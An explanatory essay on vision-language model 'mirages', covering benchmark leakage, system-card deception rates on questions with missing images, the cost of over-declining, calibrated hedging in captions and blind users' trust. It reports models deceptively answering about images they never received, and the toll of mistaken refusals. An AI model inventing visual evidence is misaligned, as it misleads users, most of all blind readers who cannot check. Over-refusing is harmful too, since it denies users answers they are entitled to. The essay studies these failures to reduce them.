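A model can also do better than chance without seeing the images. MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, has five options per question, so random guessing would get about 20% right. GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 65.5% with them. Medical knowledge, clues in the questions and test answers leaked into the training data could all have raised its score without the images.

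To show how far textual clues can go, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On a private set of test questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher on average than radiologists. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

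This result shows that the benchmark contains patterns that reveal many of the answers, and that a convincing description of visual evidence doesn't prove the model used any. It doesn't show that the model is better at diagnosis than the radiologists, because they had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark.

The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. It removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, because the filter keeps the questions on which the models' expectations lead them to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean for comparing models with each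 other, not as an absolute measure of vision.

### Missing images in system cards

OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how many of its models' responses were deceptive. Its system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, gives a rate of 87% for the earlier model o3 and 9% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering.

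OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The large drop is good evidence that training can reduce mirages. It doesn't show that the improvement extends to other kinds of request, and Asadi and colleagues still found high mirage rates for GPT-5 on their own questions.

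The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, gives these rates for the reasoning versions of two later models:

| Questions without their images | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54.0% |

This version of the test measures whether the model attempts an answer, so its results may not be comparable with GPT-5's 9%. But GPT-5.2 clearly did worse than GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed when they conflicted with admitting that the image was missing. That explains only part of the change, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the requirements were lenient.

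A required format can prevent a system from answering honestly, much as a half-finished sentence ending in "and a" forces it to name an object. Developers who require an integer could also accept a special value that means "no image".

More recent cards give less direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no missing-image result among its safety evaluations, but it reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context in health conversations when information might be missing. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead measure whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that include images.

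Anthropic tests for a broader category of hallucination. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used 500 prompts that lacked something the model needed, such as an attachment the user mentioned but didn't include, or an earlier conversation that never happened. An honest model should say what is missing. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate of the Claude models tested.

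*Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the published chart seemed to show the reverse and suggests that it may have been mislabelled. Later figures support this explanation. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on missing context and Opus 4.7 scored 91.8%, where higher is better. The remaining 6% to 8% are not mirage rates, because some of the prompts were not about images.

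### The cost of declining too often

A model that declined every question would never produce a mirage, but it would be useless. How often a model should decline depends on how often questions are unanswerable.

People who can't see what they are photographing fairly often take pictures that don't clearly show what they are asking about. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of more than 31,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs they took with their phones. More than a quarter were unanswerable, often because the picture was blurred or the object was outside the frame. In these cases the honest reply is to explain what is wrong with the picture, which also helps the user take a better one.

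To decline the right questions, a model must be able to predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues measured how many questions a model could answer with at most 1% of its answers wrong. The best models of the time were right on more than 71% of all the questions, but when they used their own probabilities to decide when to answer, they had to decline more than 92% of the questions to stay within the 1% limit. A separate component trained to predict errors raised the share that one model could answer within that limit from 6.8% to 16.3%. Today's models are much more accurate, but they face the same trade-off whenever their confidence predicts their errors poorly.

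Learning to decline in one situation may not help much in others. GPT-5's system card also includes AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. This nine-point gain is much smaller than the fall from 87% to 9% on missing images.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages to a gap in training. Models train on questions paired with the right image, so they don't learn what to do when the image is blank or belongs to another question. The proposed method first trains a model to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones. Across ten base models, the full method cut the mirage rate on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. A separate judge compared each response with a caption of the image the model had received,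 a stricter check than looking for an admission of uncertainty.

The trained models produced no mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages occurred when the models were given an incorrect image of the expected type, such as a different chest X-ray. However, the models also declined some questions about valid images.

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can matter, because most requests include the right image. If 100 out of 10,000 requests lack the right image, and a model declines 95% of those but also 5% of the other 9,900, it will correctly decline 95 requests and wrongly decline 495. About 84% of its refusals will be mistaken, and users may learn to ignore them.

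A separate detector can decide whether to release an answer, but it faces the same problem. Miah and colleagues built one that compares the question with parts of the image at successive layers of an image encoder. It cut the mirage rate to 7.5% and correctly classified images as relevant, unrelated or blank 83.5% of the time. Some of its errors may be harmless, such as mistaking a blank image for an unrelated one, but others could block good answers.

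Scoring can also encourage the right amount of caution. Anthropic subtracts the number of incorrect answers to factual questions from the number of correct ones, and counts an abstention as zero. Under this scoring, an answer is worth giving if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Most people would want a much higher threshold for a question about a medicine bottle.

### How a caption can mark uncertainty

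A caption seldom has to choose between a flat claim and a refusal. If the model is unsure whether a picture shows a bench, it has several honest options:

- Leave the object out: "A woman talking on a cell phone."
- Use a broader term: "A woman sitting on something low."
- Hedge the doubtful part: "A woman sitting, possibly on a bench."
- Give the reason for the doubt: "A woman sitting. The lower part of the picture is too dark to show what she is sitting on."

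Leaving the bench out is the safest choice, but the reader never learns that there might be one. The broader term is true in more cases but tells the reader less. Giving the reason for the uncertainty is the most useful option if the reader can take another photograph, but it makes the caption longer.

A hedge is useful only if it separates doubtful objects from certain ones. If a model's hedged objects are present 60% of the time and its unhedged ones 98% of the time, readers can use "possibly" to identify the more doubtful objects. They can't do this if the model adds "possibly" to every object, or if it gives only a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

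Hedges should therefore be calibrated, like probabilities. Researchers could check this by collecting all the objects that a model describes as possible and counting how many are actually in the images. Metrics that penalise hedged mentions discourage calibrated hedging.

An honest caption can include inferences based on expectations about the world, such as inferring a dog from a leash, as long as the reader can distinguish them from what is visible in the image.

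### Readers who cannot see the picture

Many blind people rely on captions because they can't see the picture. They can't check a caption against it as a sighted reader can, so they suffer most of the harm from a confident error.

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues began *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017) by observing and interviewing six blind or visually impaired people. The participants placed a lot of trust in automatic captions. When a caption did not fit its post, they tended to imagine details that would connect the two instead of concluding that the caption was wrong.

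An online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people then tested different wordings. People were more likely to attribute a mismatch to an error in the caption when the wording emphasised the chance of being wrong than when it emphasised the chance of being right, although "10% likely to be wrong" and "90% likely to be right" express the same probability. Calibrated numbers are therefore not enough, because the wording affects how much people trust them.

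In these studies, something about the caption seemed out of place. But a typical hallucinated object fits the scene, like a sink in a kitchen, so readers have no reason to question it. Readers who doubt a caption only when they notice a mismatch, such as a surfboard in a kitchen, will therefore miss many of the errors that captioning models are most likely to make.

People who use these tools trust them only partly. For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Gonzalez Penuela, Collins and colleagues had 16 blind and low-vision people keep a diary for two weeks while using an AI description app. On average, participants rated their trust in the descriptions at 2.43 out of 4 and their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5. They often asked what objects they already knew looked like, but some used the app to avoid touching dangerous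 things, and a wrong description could then hurt them.

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check such tools. The participants experimented with the tools to learn their limits, used their other senses, compared results from different devices and decided when to ask a sighted person. They also wanted better ways to challenge an answer.

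Some of these checks are more independent than others. Touching the seat settles whether there is a bench. Asking the same model again may not, since most of the false objects Zheng and colleagues found recurred under at least two of their five prompts. A second app may be biased toward the same objects when it describes a kitchen. A sighted person can check the picture itself, but users often want to avoid depending on other people.

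Asking a model whether a specific object is in the image can still help, because models sometimes answer "no" about objects they have just described. An app could run this check before it reads out a caption, and tell the user which objects failed. The user could then decide whether to reach for a bench that may not be there.
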